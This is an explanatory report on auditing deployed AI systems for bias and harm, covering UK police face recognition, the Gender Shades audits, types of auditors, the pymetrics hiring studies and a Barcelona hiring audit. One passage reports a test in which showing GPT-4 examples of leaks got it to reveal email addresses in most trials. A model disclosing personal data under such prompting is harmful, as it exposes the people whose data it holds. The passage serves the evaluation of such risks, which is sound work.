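# Auditing and debugging deployed AI systems for bias and harm

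## What it means to audit and debug a deployed AI system

To audit an AI system is to test it systematically against a stated standard and report the result to someone who can act on it. Employers use AI systems to screen job applicants, banks to decide on loans, and police forces to look for suspects. These systems can treat some groups worse than others, or do harm that nobody intended, and auditors try to find out when this happens. Debugging then means finding the cause of the failure, fixing it and confirming that the fix works. Different people often do the two jobs. For example, an outside researcher can show that a face-analysis product makes more mistakes on dark-skinned women without learning why, but only the company behind the product can change it.

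Researchers have used "audit" loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complained that it had come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it more narrowly as an independent assessment of an identified target against explicit expectations, done for accountability. Even a team inside the company counts as independent if it is separate from the engineers who built the system. The identified target matters more. Nobody is accountable for a hypothetical model, so a study of fairness in one is not an audit.

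In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) says accountability requires a person or body that can demand information about what was done, discuss it with those responsible, and impose a sanction. Kun holds that without the sanction there is no accountability. This is why the definition of an audit includes "someone who can act". A careful test may be good research, but it doesn't protect people unless it reaches someone with the power to stop or fix the system or punish those responsible.

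Auditing resembles other kinds of testing, such as benchmarking and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare many models. It doesn't set a passing score and usually isn't tied to a particular use. Auditors often run benchmarks, but they also have to specify which product they are testing, what counts as failing and who should be told about failures. In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. One success proves that a failure can happen, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users encounter it or which users do, because the testers were looking for it.

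A reviewer using a compliance checklist confirms that policies, documents and sign-offs exist, possibly without anybody running the system. Checking a company's processes has some value. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) cites studies from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their tax after auditors began to examine internal practices as well as accounts. Still, a company can hold every required document for a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, and the reviewer would have to test the tool's decisions to discover the problem.

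### Why the deployed system is the thing that fails

A deployed system is a model together with the data, settings, software and people through which it affects anyone in real use. The face search that British police run on their national database shows why auditors need to examine the whole system rather than the model alone.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, buys the matching algorithm from Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, police and other agencies run about 25,000 searches a month, comparing a picture of an unknown person with some 19 million custody photographs. The algorithm returns photographs that score above a confidence threshold as potential matches. At one of the lower threshold settings, the laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a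 match when the person is not in the database. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives the rates as 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents to trace what happened next. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that was a drop from 14,000 searches to 3,500. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Nobody retrained or replaced the model. How biased it was on the same photographs depended heavily on the threshold, which police officers chose. An auditor who had tested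 only at the higher threshold would have approved a configuration that the police had stopped using.

The people who act on a system's output are also part of the system. The Home Office defends retrospective facial recognition on the grounds that a trained operator and then an investigator look at every potential match, and that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know this, and that officers had relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases (Guardian account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

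An earlier dispute in the United States was about the same issue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product and got 28 false matches with mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used an 80% confidence threshold, when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting. Vecchione and colleagues sensibly conclude that auditors should test systems under the conditions in which people actually use them, even if the manual recommends others.

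A responsibility failure is a harm or unfair outcome that an identifiable organisation had a duty to prevent or correct. Working out whose duty it was takes some care, because a deployed system usually involves at least a developer, which builds the model or product, and a deployer, which uses it on or for other people. In the police case, Cognitec is the developer and the forces are deployers, and the police chiefs went back to a setting they knew was biased. British public bodies have a legal duty to have "due regard" to equality, so that decision may be a responsibility failure, though the police could argue that they met the duty by weighing the bias before accepting it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. No one told the UK's data regulator, the ICO, about the bias until late that month, which its deputy commissioner called disappointing in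 the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### Where the method came from

Auditors of algorithms took their basic method from field experiments on discrimination. Civic groups and researchers in the United States ran early experiments of this kind in the 1940s and 1950s, when few statutes protected civil rights and information was the main means of persuasion. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits that sent testers to ask about homes in person. Later researchers instead sent employers invented résumés that matched except for a name signalling race or sex. In the best-known of these experiments, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, and applicants with names common among Black Americans got markedly fewer calls back.

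Changing one attribute while holding everything else fixed makes it much easier to tell what caused a difference in treatment, but experiments that do this often cover only part of the decision process. Of more than 100 hiring experiments in one review that Vecchione and colleagues cite, only 13 followed the process as far as a job offer, and substantial further discrimination took place after the callback.

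In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed applying the audit method from housing research to internet platforms. They opened with SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines owned and used to rank its own flights above better ones. The airline's president told Congress that this was the reason for building it. Regulators responded in 1984 by making the ranking criteria public. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because an algorithm may produce a harmful result only in combination with its data, which people can't see by reading the code. They described five audit designs: inspecting the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, using software to run fake accounts, and recruiting real people as testers. They thought the last was the most promising. They also expected more resistance than housing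 researchers had met, because an algorithm audit usually singles out one company, while a housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general.

### The sequence of work

From start to finish, auditing and debugging a system takes nine steps:

1. Choose the auditor.
2. Set the scope: which system, which harm, which standard.
3. Get evidence.
4. Measure.
5. Find the cause.
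6. Repair.
7. Retest.
8. Monitor the system in use.
9. Report.

In practice, the steps don't always happen in order. Reporting in particular tends to happen more than once, since somebody has to hear about a failure before repairing it. Published schemes often stop before the repair. Kun compared a seven-stage scheme by Ojewale and colleagues with a general model of accountability and found that the scheme had no stage for updating the system.

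### Gender Shades and the retest

The best-known early audit to follow most of these steps began in 2017. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Gebru at Microsoft Research, so on a strict reading the audit was independent of IBM and Face++ but not of Microsoft. The researchers' standard was that the products should work about equally well for everyone and that companies should close any gaps, but they set no pass mark.

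Like any paying customer, the researchers could only submit pictures and read the answers. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), and darker-skinned women made up just 4.4% of one of them. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the lower three types as lighter and the upper three as darker.

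Overall, the products classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, which a vendor could have advertised. But the error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product, the most accurate of the three, misclassified about 80 of the 1,270 people, and about 56 of those 80 were among the 271 darker-skinned women.

Poor photographs were not the main cause of this gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones. In that group, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. Zero errors among the 91 lighter-skinned people is compatible with a true error rate of around 3%, so the gap is real, but its exact size is uncertain. Without access to the models or their training data, Buolamwini and Gebru could offer only a plausible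 guess that the training data contained few faces like those of the misclassified women.

They sent the results to the three companies on 19 December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about 190 days. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

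| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

*Error rates in guessing male or female, on the same parliamentary portraits.*

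IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors measured. The company had counted only the answers in which its product was more than 99% confident, and the choice of confidence threshold affects the measured error rate.

The table suggests, but does not prove, that public naming works. All three named companies improved within seven months, mostly for the group that had fared worst, while the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, still had error rates like those of the named companies a year before. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The sample of five companies is also very small and not random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police used its product and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades,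 so one of the "unnamed" companies already knew about the audit. The named companies also got a private warning before the publicity, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of public naming from that of the warning.

The better evidence that the audit had an effect is that IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The audit very probably changed what those two companies worked on, but the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

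The improvement also seems to have been largely limited to what the auditors had tested. In October 2019 Raji and colleagues used photographs of 80 celebrities to test systems from Microsoft and Amazon, which had already been publicly audited, and Clarifai, which had not. On guessing sex, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. On guessing age, which no one had publicly audited, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, with darker-skinned women again worst off. Amazon's apparent leap from 2018 deserves some caution, because celebrity photographs are a different test from parliamentary portraits, and quite possibly an easier one if the same faces were in the training data. The choice of photographs is less likely to explain the difference between the two tasks, since both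 used the same ones.

These products are no longer current, and IBM left the face recognition market in 2020. The concern today is mostly with systems that identify people, where a mistake can put an innocent person under suspicion. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) covers the US standards agency's latest tests of whether algorithms can tell if two pictures show the same person. The ranking of the best algorithms had changed, but the differences between demographic groups had persisted. In Britain, inspectors reported in November 2025 that the police algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects. By December, the Home Office had bought a replacement that it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and it planned to try the new algorithm in operation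 early in 2026.

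## Who performs audits, and what each can and cannot do

The Gender Shades researchers chose which products to audit and could publish without anyone's permission, but they could not inspect the products' internals. A company's own staff can inspect everything but may need permission to share what they find. Much of the debate over who should audit AI systems is about this trade-off between access and independence.

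The usual labels for auditors don't reliably show who paid for an audit, so it is safer to find that out than to rely on the label. An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit. In a commissioned audit the organisation chooses and pays an outside body, and in an independent audit it neither pays nor controls the auditor. But Birhane and colleagues class commissioned auditors as "internal", because they have a contract with the company, while the same auditors are "independent" under the EU's Digital Services Act. Companies and lawmakers also use "third-party", which can mean either a commissioned or an independent auditor.

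Much of the evidence on auditors' working conditions comes from *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), which identified 438 people at 189 organisations who did audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 of them and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 56 of the 152 had taken part in an audit. Twelve had done so as internal auditors, 16 as commissioned auditors and 11 as independent ones, so any comparison between the types rests on about a dozen people each. The survey gives a useful but rough picture, since most respondents were American and it predates the current generation of chatbots and agents.

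### Internal teams

An internal team can see the training data, code and user complaints, and can question the engineers. In the field scan, 58% of commissioned auditors and half of independent ones lacked the data or technical access they needed, but none of the internal auditors did. Internal auditors are also well placed to get a fault fixed, since they work for the only organisation that can fix it.

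The employer pays for internal audits and usually keeps the results, so an internal team can embarrass a product manager but seldom the company. These audits can still work as they should. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case became news in 2018, but people outside a company normally don't hear about such reviews.

Internal teams tend to miss problems that management would rather not know about. An audit lead at a social media company told the field scan's interviewers that firms avoid investigating their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that lawyers block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". The same audit lead thought that auditors were safest in the risk and compliance department,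 but that it was also the worst place for them because the people who build models hate working with it.

### Commissioned firms

A commissioned auditor sees what its contract allows, which can include source code that no outsider would get. The audited organisation pays for the audit, and the contract usually also determines whether anyone else may read the report. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a specialist firm, audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, by reviewing its documents and interviewing people inside and outside the company. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the full report, so most readers of its publicity could not easily check its account of the results.

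Payment from a client can affect an audit's result even without bribery. Where a standard is vague, the auditor decides what counts as passing, and the client can choose an auditor whose tests are easy. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, describe this as a market that rewards minimal compliance. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are also small organisations that can come to depend on the AI companies they assess.

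Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, which acts as a check on them. If AI auditors faced the same liability, they would have reason to narrow their work. *Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quotes a commenter who thought that AI audits should then stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. That would make it easier to prove an auditor wrong, but it would also leave out any harm the question did not mention, which is already the main weakness of commissioned audits.

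### Academic researchers

Universities and research grants pay for most academic audits. The researchers choose which system to audit and can name the company when they publish. They usually see only what a customer or user sees, and sometimes less. Birhane and colleagues mention an audit of Proctorio, a product that watches students during online exams, in which the auditors tested OpenCV, the open-source software it uses. Such a test can give good reason to worry about the product, but the vendor may have corrected the fault in its own version or added a new one.

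Outsiders who audit hiring miss a lot. Experiments with invented résumés can't show whether software or a recruiter made the choice. Tests on a copy of a hiring algorithm don't show what happened to real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) adds that a study of a single employer can't show whether people rejected there also get rejected elsewhere.

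### Journalists and campaign groups

Newsrooms and campaign groups have about as little access as academics, and readers, donors or foundations fund them. Their strength is publicity. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica found that risk scores sold by Northpointe to predict whether defendants would reoffend wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Companies seem to need this kind of pressure, since 89% of respondents to the field scan agreed that companies don't act on ethical problems with AI without it.

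Gathering evidence for an audit can be legally risky. A journalist who audits algorithms told the interviewers that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that can make it a crime to break a website's terms of service, as automated data collection often does. A federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the law, but the journalist said that other courts disagreed and that the legal threat remained. Birhane and colleagues note that external auditors also risk corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods. Some of those attacks have merit, since outsiders often have to guess which settings real customers use, as in Amazon's dispute with the ACLU.

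The same journalist said algorithms do the most harm where they are least visible. This is a particular problem for newsrooms, which need documents or a victim who knows an algorithm was involved.

### Government bodies

Taxpayers fund government auditors, and a government can give them powers that no other outsider has. British police inspectors, for example, could find out how officers were using and misreading face matches, which a researcher testing the algorithm from outside could not have learned. The US government goes further in car safety, where its highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

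A government auditor is independent of the company but not necessarily of the government, which may want the industry to grow or may use the system itself. The United States has a small federal centre for testing advanced AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), inside the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two unnamed former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

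In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a related report from the news site The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the national cyber director and the head of the science and technology office. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited those two to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

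Both accounts depend on unnamed officials, and neither reports that anyone changed a finding. The centre's other troubles are easier to confirm. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader; one director lasted days and the next a few months. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. This probably matters most, because without those reports outsiders can't tell whether the White House is influencing the centre's conclusions.

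The centre's access to models also depends on the companies' consent, which removes much of the advantage a public auditor has over a private one. The leading companies first agreed to share details of their models with the centre voluntarily, under President Biden. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, without saying how the government would monitor it.

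### Users acting together

People who use or are affected by a system sometimes find faults that no professional thought to look for. Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping software seemed biased. In 2021 the company released the code and offered cash prizes at DEF CON, a hacker conference, to anyone who could demonstrate bias or potential harm. The users who first noticed the problem were unpaid and had no special access, but they could embarrass the company publicly.

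Picture cropping suited this approach because anyone could see the result and post a comparison. A rejected loan applicant sees only one decision, so applicants would have to pool their cases to discover a pattern, and many don't know that an algorithm was involved.

In a participatory audit, organisers bring users together and let them help decide what counts as a failure. Rezk and colleagues ran three such workshops at the University of Glasgow with 21 people, paying each £40. Participants searched a copy of Wikipedia using a purpose-built search engine that could rank results either by matching keywords or with a neural network that takes account of meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword ranker scored 0.09 on a standard measure of ranking quality and the neural ranker scored a perfect 1.

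Participants did more than judge whether results were relevant. They discussed how rankings affect what people believe and how groups appear, and they wanted to know which documents the engine searched and how someone could challenge a result, none of which a relevance score measures. But they missed manipulations that the researchers had made to one of the rankings. They had come to trust the more convincing system and checked it less carefully. The group was small and recruited on a university campus, so the study doesn't show how often this happens. Still, it suggests that we shouldn't rely on users alone to find faults in a system that usually works well, as many AI products now do.

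### Access against independence: the two pymetrics studies

Outside researchers have examined the hiring vendor pymetrics's tools twice on different terms, which gives an unusual chance to compare two audit arrangements. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model then recommends some of them for a job, and employers rarely look further at the rest.

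Wilson and colleagues published the first study in 2021. pymetrics funded it, and several of the company's employees were co-authors. Bommasani and colleagues did the later study under a written agreement that barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing the research.

| | Wilson and colleagues (2021) | Bommasani and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | pymetrics paid and its staff co-wrote the study | pymetrics supplied data and had no veto |
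| Material | Source code and seven models, with tests on deliberately biased data | Recommendations on real applicants from 2018 to 2022 |
| Question | Does the software apply the vendor's safeguard against biased outcomes? | Do racial groups fare worse at particular jobs, and do the same people face rejection everywhere? |
| Conclusion | Yes, in the seven models | Yes, at some jobs and for some people |

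*Two outside examinations of the same hiring vendor.*

Wilson and colleagues found that pymetrics had constrained the seven models during training to avoid adverse impact, which is a gap in selection rates big enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment rules. A model can meet that constraint in training and still produce a gap among the people who apply for a particular job. Their study therefore supported a claim about how pymetrics built its software. An applicant, or an employer worried about being sued, would care more about whether the software produces a gap among actual applicants.

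The comparison can't show that the money explains the difference, because the studies used different material as well as different terms. There is also no evidence that pymetrics steered the first study away from real outcomes. The second study does establish that a vendor can open commercially sensitive data to researchers and give up control of the findings.

Even so, the researchers depended on pymetrics. They signed non-disclosure agreements covering proprietary information, and their access ended in December 2025. They discussed their data cleaning with the company's data scientists, and for one simulation they had to ask pymetrics to run its own models on a sample of applicants. The work was also slow. The data end in December 2022 and the paper appeared in June 2026, too late to help anyone who applied in between.

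Other auditors cannot count on the same offer. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. They are probably right to worry, because a vendor that reads the paper will see that pymetrics cooperated more than its competitors and got worse publicity for it.

### The charge of audit washing

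Critics speak of "audit washing" when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make a product look trustworthy. The first pymetrics study drew similar criticism in an open letter from many members of the research community around FAccT, the conference where the study appeared. They objected that pymetrics was advertising a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had funded and helped to write. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, also said in the field scan that a legal requirement for "audits" could bring "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses". *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

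Defenders of commissioned audits reply that an auditor on strict terms still finds faults, whoever pays. Two cases partly support them. Amazon's reviewers found discrimination even though Amazon paid them, and the second pymetrics study shows that unwelcome findings can reach the public when the company has no veto. But that study was independent research by people who were not hoping for repeat business, so it doesn't show that a paid firm on the same terms would have looked as hard.

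The charge also fits some commissioned audits much better than others. Wilson and colleagues published their full methods and results, so anyone could see how little their pymetrics study covered. HireVue's critics had a more serious complaint, because the company publicised conclusions from a report while restricting access to it. Few auditors disclose as much as Wilson and colleagues did. When Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven gave any documentation and four linked to results. Several cited client confidentiality, although 82% of respondents favoured some mandatory disclosure.

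### Which audits lead to change

Finding a fault is often easier than getting it fixed. In the field scan, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation never made, which suggests that many clients are willing to pay for findings and then ignore them. Of 43 auditors, 28 said they needed but lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to deal with problems within a set time. About half lacked the power to require changes before the system went into use.

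Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, along with cases from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies, and compared what the auditors wanted with what happened afterwards. Only some of the audits led to the accountability the auditors sought, and recalls, redesigns, bans and new policies were fairly uncommon. The researchers connect success to an audit's design, methods and institutional setting, and they treat communication and advocacy as a distinct stage of the work.

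Their academic sample came from computing conferences and left out economics, sociology, and general journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. It may therefore be missing unusually well-publicized audits, which would make academic work look less effective than it is. Still, the two studies used quite different methods, and both found that audits often change nothing.

### Questions for choosing an auditor

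The right auditor depends on who needs to believe the result. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) sorts auditors into low, medium and high independence and treats each level as suited to different purposes. A company that wants to find faults before customers do should start with its own staff, who can begin immediately and have full access to the system. If it wants to convince the public or a court that the system is fair, it should use more independent auditors. For a high-stakes system, it makes sense to use both.

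More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside the companies building the most advanced AI. Several of its conditions would suit any audit. The forum also has a longer standard for evaluators, called AEF-1, which a critic has picked apart in Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Together with the cases above, they suggest these questions:

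1. **Who chose the auditor, and does any payment depend on the findings?** The open letter rules out such payments. It also rules out evaluators that the company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with it.
2. **What other ties does the auditor have?** Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in the industry. None of this proves that an evaluation was biased, but a buyer can easily ask about it.
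3. **Does the auditor need the company's goodwill to be let in again?** This pressure exists even when no money changes hands. A written right to return, agreed before the first test, would reduce it.
4. **Who decides what to publish?** The auditor should have the final say. The company can reasonably ask to correct factual errors and protect real trade secrets, so the contract should define both.
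5. **Who set the question?** An accurate answer to a narrow question can mislead, as the first pymetrics study might have. Ask what the auditor wanted to test and could not.
6. **Will the report describe the test well enough for someone else to judge it?** Bogen wants auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system. The open letter adds the kind of access they had.
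7. **Has the auditor spoken to people whom the system affects?** In the field scan, 19 of 46 auditors called involving them critical, but only two supplied documents showing that they had done it.
8. **Who has promised to act on the findings, and by what date?** It is best to get this in writing before the audit starts, while the company still doesn't know what the auditor will find.

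## Deciding what to test

The worry that prompts an audit is usually too vague to test. For example, "the hiring software may be unfair to women" doesn't specify which decisions to examine, which women to include, or how large a gap matters. An auditor has to settle these points before collecting results, and these choices largely determine what the audit can find.

### From a worry to a test plan

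The auditor starts by mapping the system, following a case from input to consequence. For a hiring tool, the map might run from the employer's job description through the search or score to the interview and the offer. At each step the auditor notes who or what decides, what information they use and what record remains. The map has to describe one particular use, because the same model can do different harm in another. O'Neil (2023), in *Auditing as policy*, gives the example of a diabetes risk score, which a doctor could use to keep a patient well and an employer could use to avoid hiring the same person.

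The next step is to list possible harms, each naming a group of people and an outcome on which they might do worse. O'Neil's firm, which audited HireVue, builds the list by asking people how the system could fail them. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the firm's "Ethical Matrix", a grid with a row for each group and a column for each concern. For example, when an algorithm blocks payments it considers fraudulent, a wrongly blocked payment is a major problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company, while a missed fraud hurts the company and hardly matters to honest customers. An engineer who measured only overall accuracy would count the two errors as equally bad.

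The auditor then ranks the harms by how likely they are, how many people they would affect and how badly. In the matrix, red marks grave harm or a violation of a hard constraint, such as a law, and the auditor tests the red cells first. The ranking is provisional because auditors often can't tell at first whether a concern is real, as O'Neil noted in a statement to the US Senate.

The firm tried the method on Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave harmful diet advice. The matrix had two red cells, one for bad advice to people with eating disorders and one for lost trust in the association. The article says that an audit could have prevented the failure. That may be true, but the firm made up the stakeholders' concerns and already knew what had gone wrong.

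An auditor also needs to choose a measure for each harm. O'Neil describes a hiring algorithm that scores candidates from 1 to 100 and sorts them into three tiers, from which managers choose whom to interview. An auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, the percentage of each group in each tier, or the percentage interviewed, and these measures can give different results. Suppose men and women both average 60, but men's scores are more spread out, so that 20% of men and 10% of women reach the top tier. The averages would show no difference, although women reach the top tier half as often as men.

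The auditor should write down what counts as failure before seeing any results. This makes it harder for a paid auditor to pick measures that suit the client, a risk that ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes. Colorado's draft rules for life insurers, which O'Neil's firm helped to prepare, are an example of a specific standard. They listed the factors that could legitimately explain a racial gap in approval rates, such as policy type and whether the applicant smoked. If a statistically significant gap of more than five percentage points remained after accounting for these factors, the insurer had to investigate further.

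Meta's settlement with the US government over housing advertisements also set pass marks in advance, which made Meta's commitments enforceable. The Justice Department had alleged that Meta's algorithms showed these advertisements to a different mix of people, by sex and estimated race, from the audience eligible to see them. The settlement called this difference the variance. If women made up 50% of the eligible audience but 58% of the people who saw an advertisement, the variance would be 8%. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, found that 93.7% of housing advertisements with at least 300 views had a variance of 10% or less for sex, against a required 90.2%. For race, the figure was 83.8%, against a required 80.1%. Meta therefore passed even though about one in six of these advertisements had a racial variance above 10%, which shows why the choice of pass mark also needs to be justified.

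How the auditor combines results also matters. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how test results for one risk, the leaking of personal data, become a grade. It uses published tests of GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, in which researchers gave the model email addresses and tried to make it reveal them. It did so in 0% of trials when they simply asked, 51% after they showed it one example of such a leak and 84% after three. Eticas, the audit firm behind the taxonomy, gave these results severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 and based the grade on the worst score, which produced an E, the lowest grade. The average leak rate of 45% would have hidden that the model reliably withheld the addresses only when researchers simply asked for them.

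But the leak rates were public before Eticas graded them, so the example can't show that anyone set the thresholds without knowing the rates. The firm also keeps its thresholds for other risks private. A client should ask to see them before the audit starts.

### An internal audit framework, step by step

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, put much of this work into a fixed order for companies that audit their own products before launch. Most of them worked at Google. They call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they illustrate it with two invented projects: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens for child abuse. It has five stages:

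1. Scoping. Auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could affect and which ethical principles the company has promised to follow. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and hardly touch the system itself.
2. Mapping. They chart the system and the people building it, interview staff and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists each way a product could fail and what would follow. A false alarm from the screening tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The photo booth might ignore customers who smile differently because of autism or cultural norms.
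3. Collecting documents. Using a checklist, they gather the records of the data, the model and the design decisions. If records are missing, they may make the product team write them.
4. Testing. They try to provoke the failures on their list, then rate each risk as high, middle or low by combining its likelihood with its severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a repair plan with the engineers and file a report. The photo booth could go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off by default. The company might cancel the screening tool.

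The same stages work for a product already in use, where auditors can add complaints and records of real decisions to the list of failures. But the framework doesn't specify how much error rates may differ between groups. Raji and colleagues raise this question only when they discuss repairs, after the testing. By then a company with a launch date has a reason to accept whatever difference it found, so it would be better to set the limit during scoping. The paper explains how to run such an audit, but because both projects are invented, it provides no evidence that the audit catches more faults than other methods.

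### Seven stages in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) used real records to audit a whole hiring process, in which Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and draw up shortlists. The data contain about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times.

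Galdón-Clavell founded and runs Eticas, which sells such audits. Her biography at CPDP, a privacy conference, calls the algorithmic audit Eticas's flagship product. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, Eticas is also a partner in the EU research project that funded the work. The paper concludes that organisations need broad audits and continuous monitoring, and Mozilla describes Eticas software that automates monitoring. This is a good reason to check the argument the paper builds on its figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

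The map has seven stages:

| Stage | Who or what decides | What the agency could not check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A vacancy arrives | Employer | Whether the requirements discriminate, since no procedure existed for reviewing them |
| 2. An analyst takes the vacancy | Agency | Whether analysts make consistent decisions |
| 3. The analyst picks search terms | Analyst | Which terms the analyst used |
| 4. The analyst runs a search | Analyst and TalentClue | Which filters the analyst used, and how TalentClue matches and ranks people |
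| 5. Profiles come back | TalentClue | Whom the search left out |
| 6. The analyst makes a shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst chose or rejected anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | What happened to most of the people on the shortlist |

*The hiring process at Barcelona Activa.*

The map exposed serious problems before anyone calculated a ratio. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not give the agency or the auditor its matching method, the weight it puts on each signal or the results of any fairness tests it had run. Barcelona Activa therefore could not check the main tool of a service it was responsible for.

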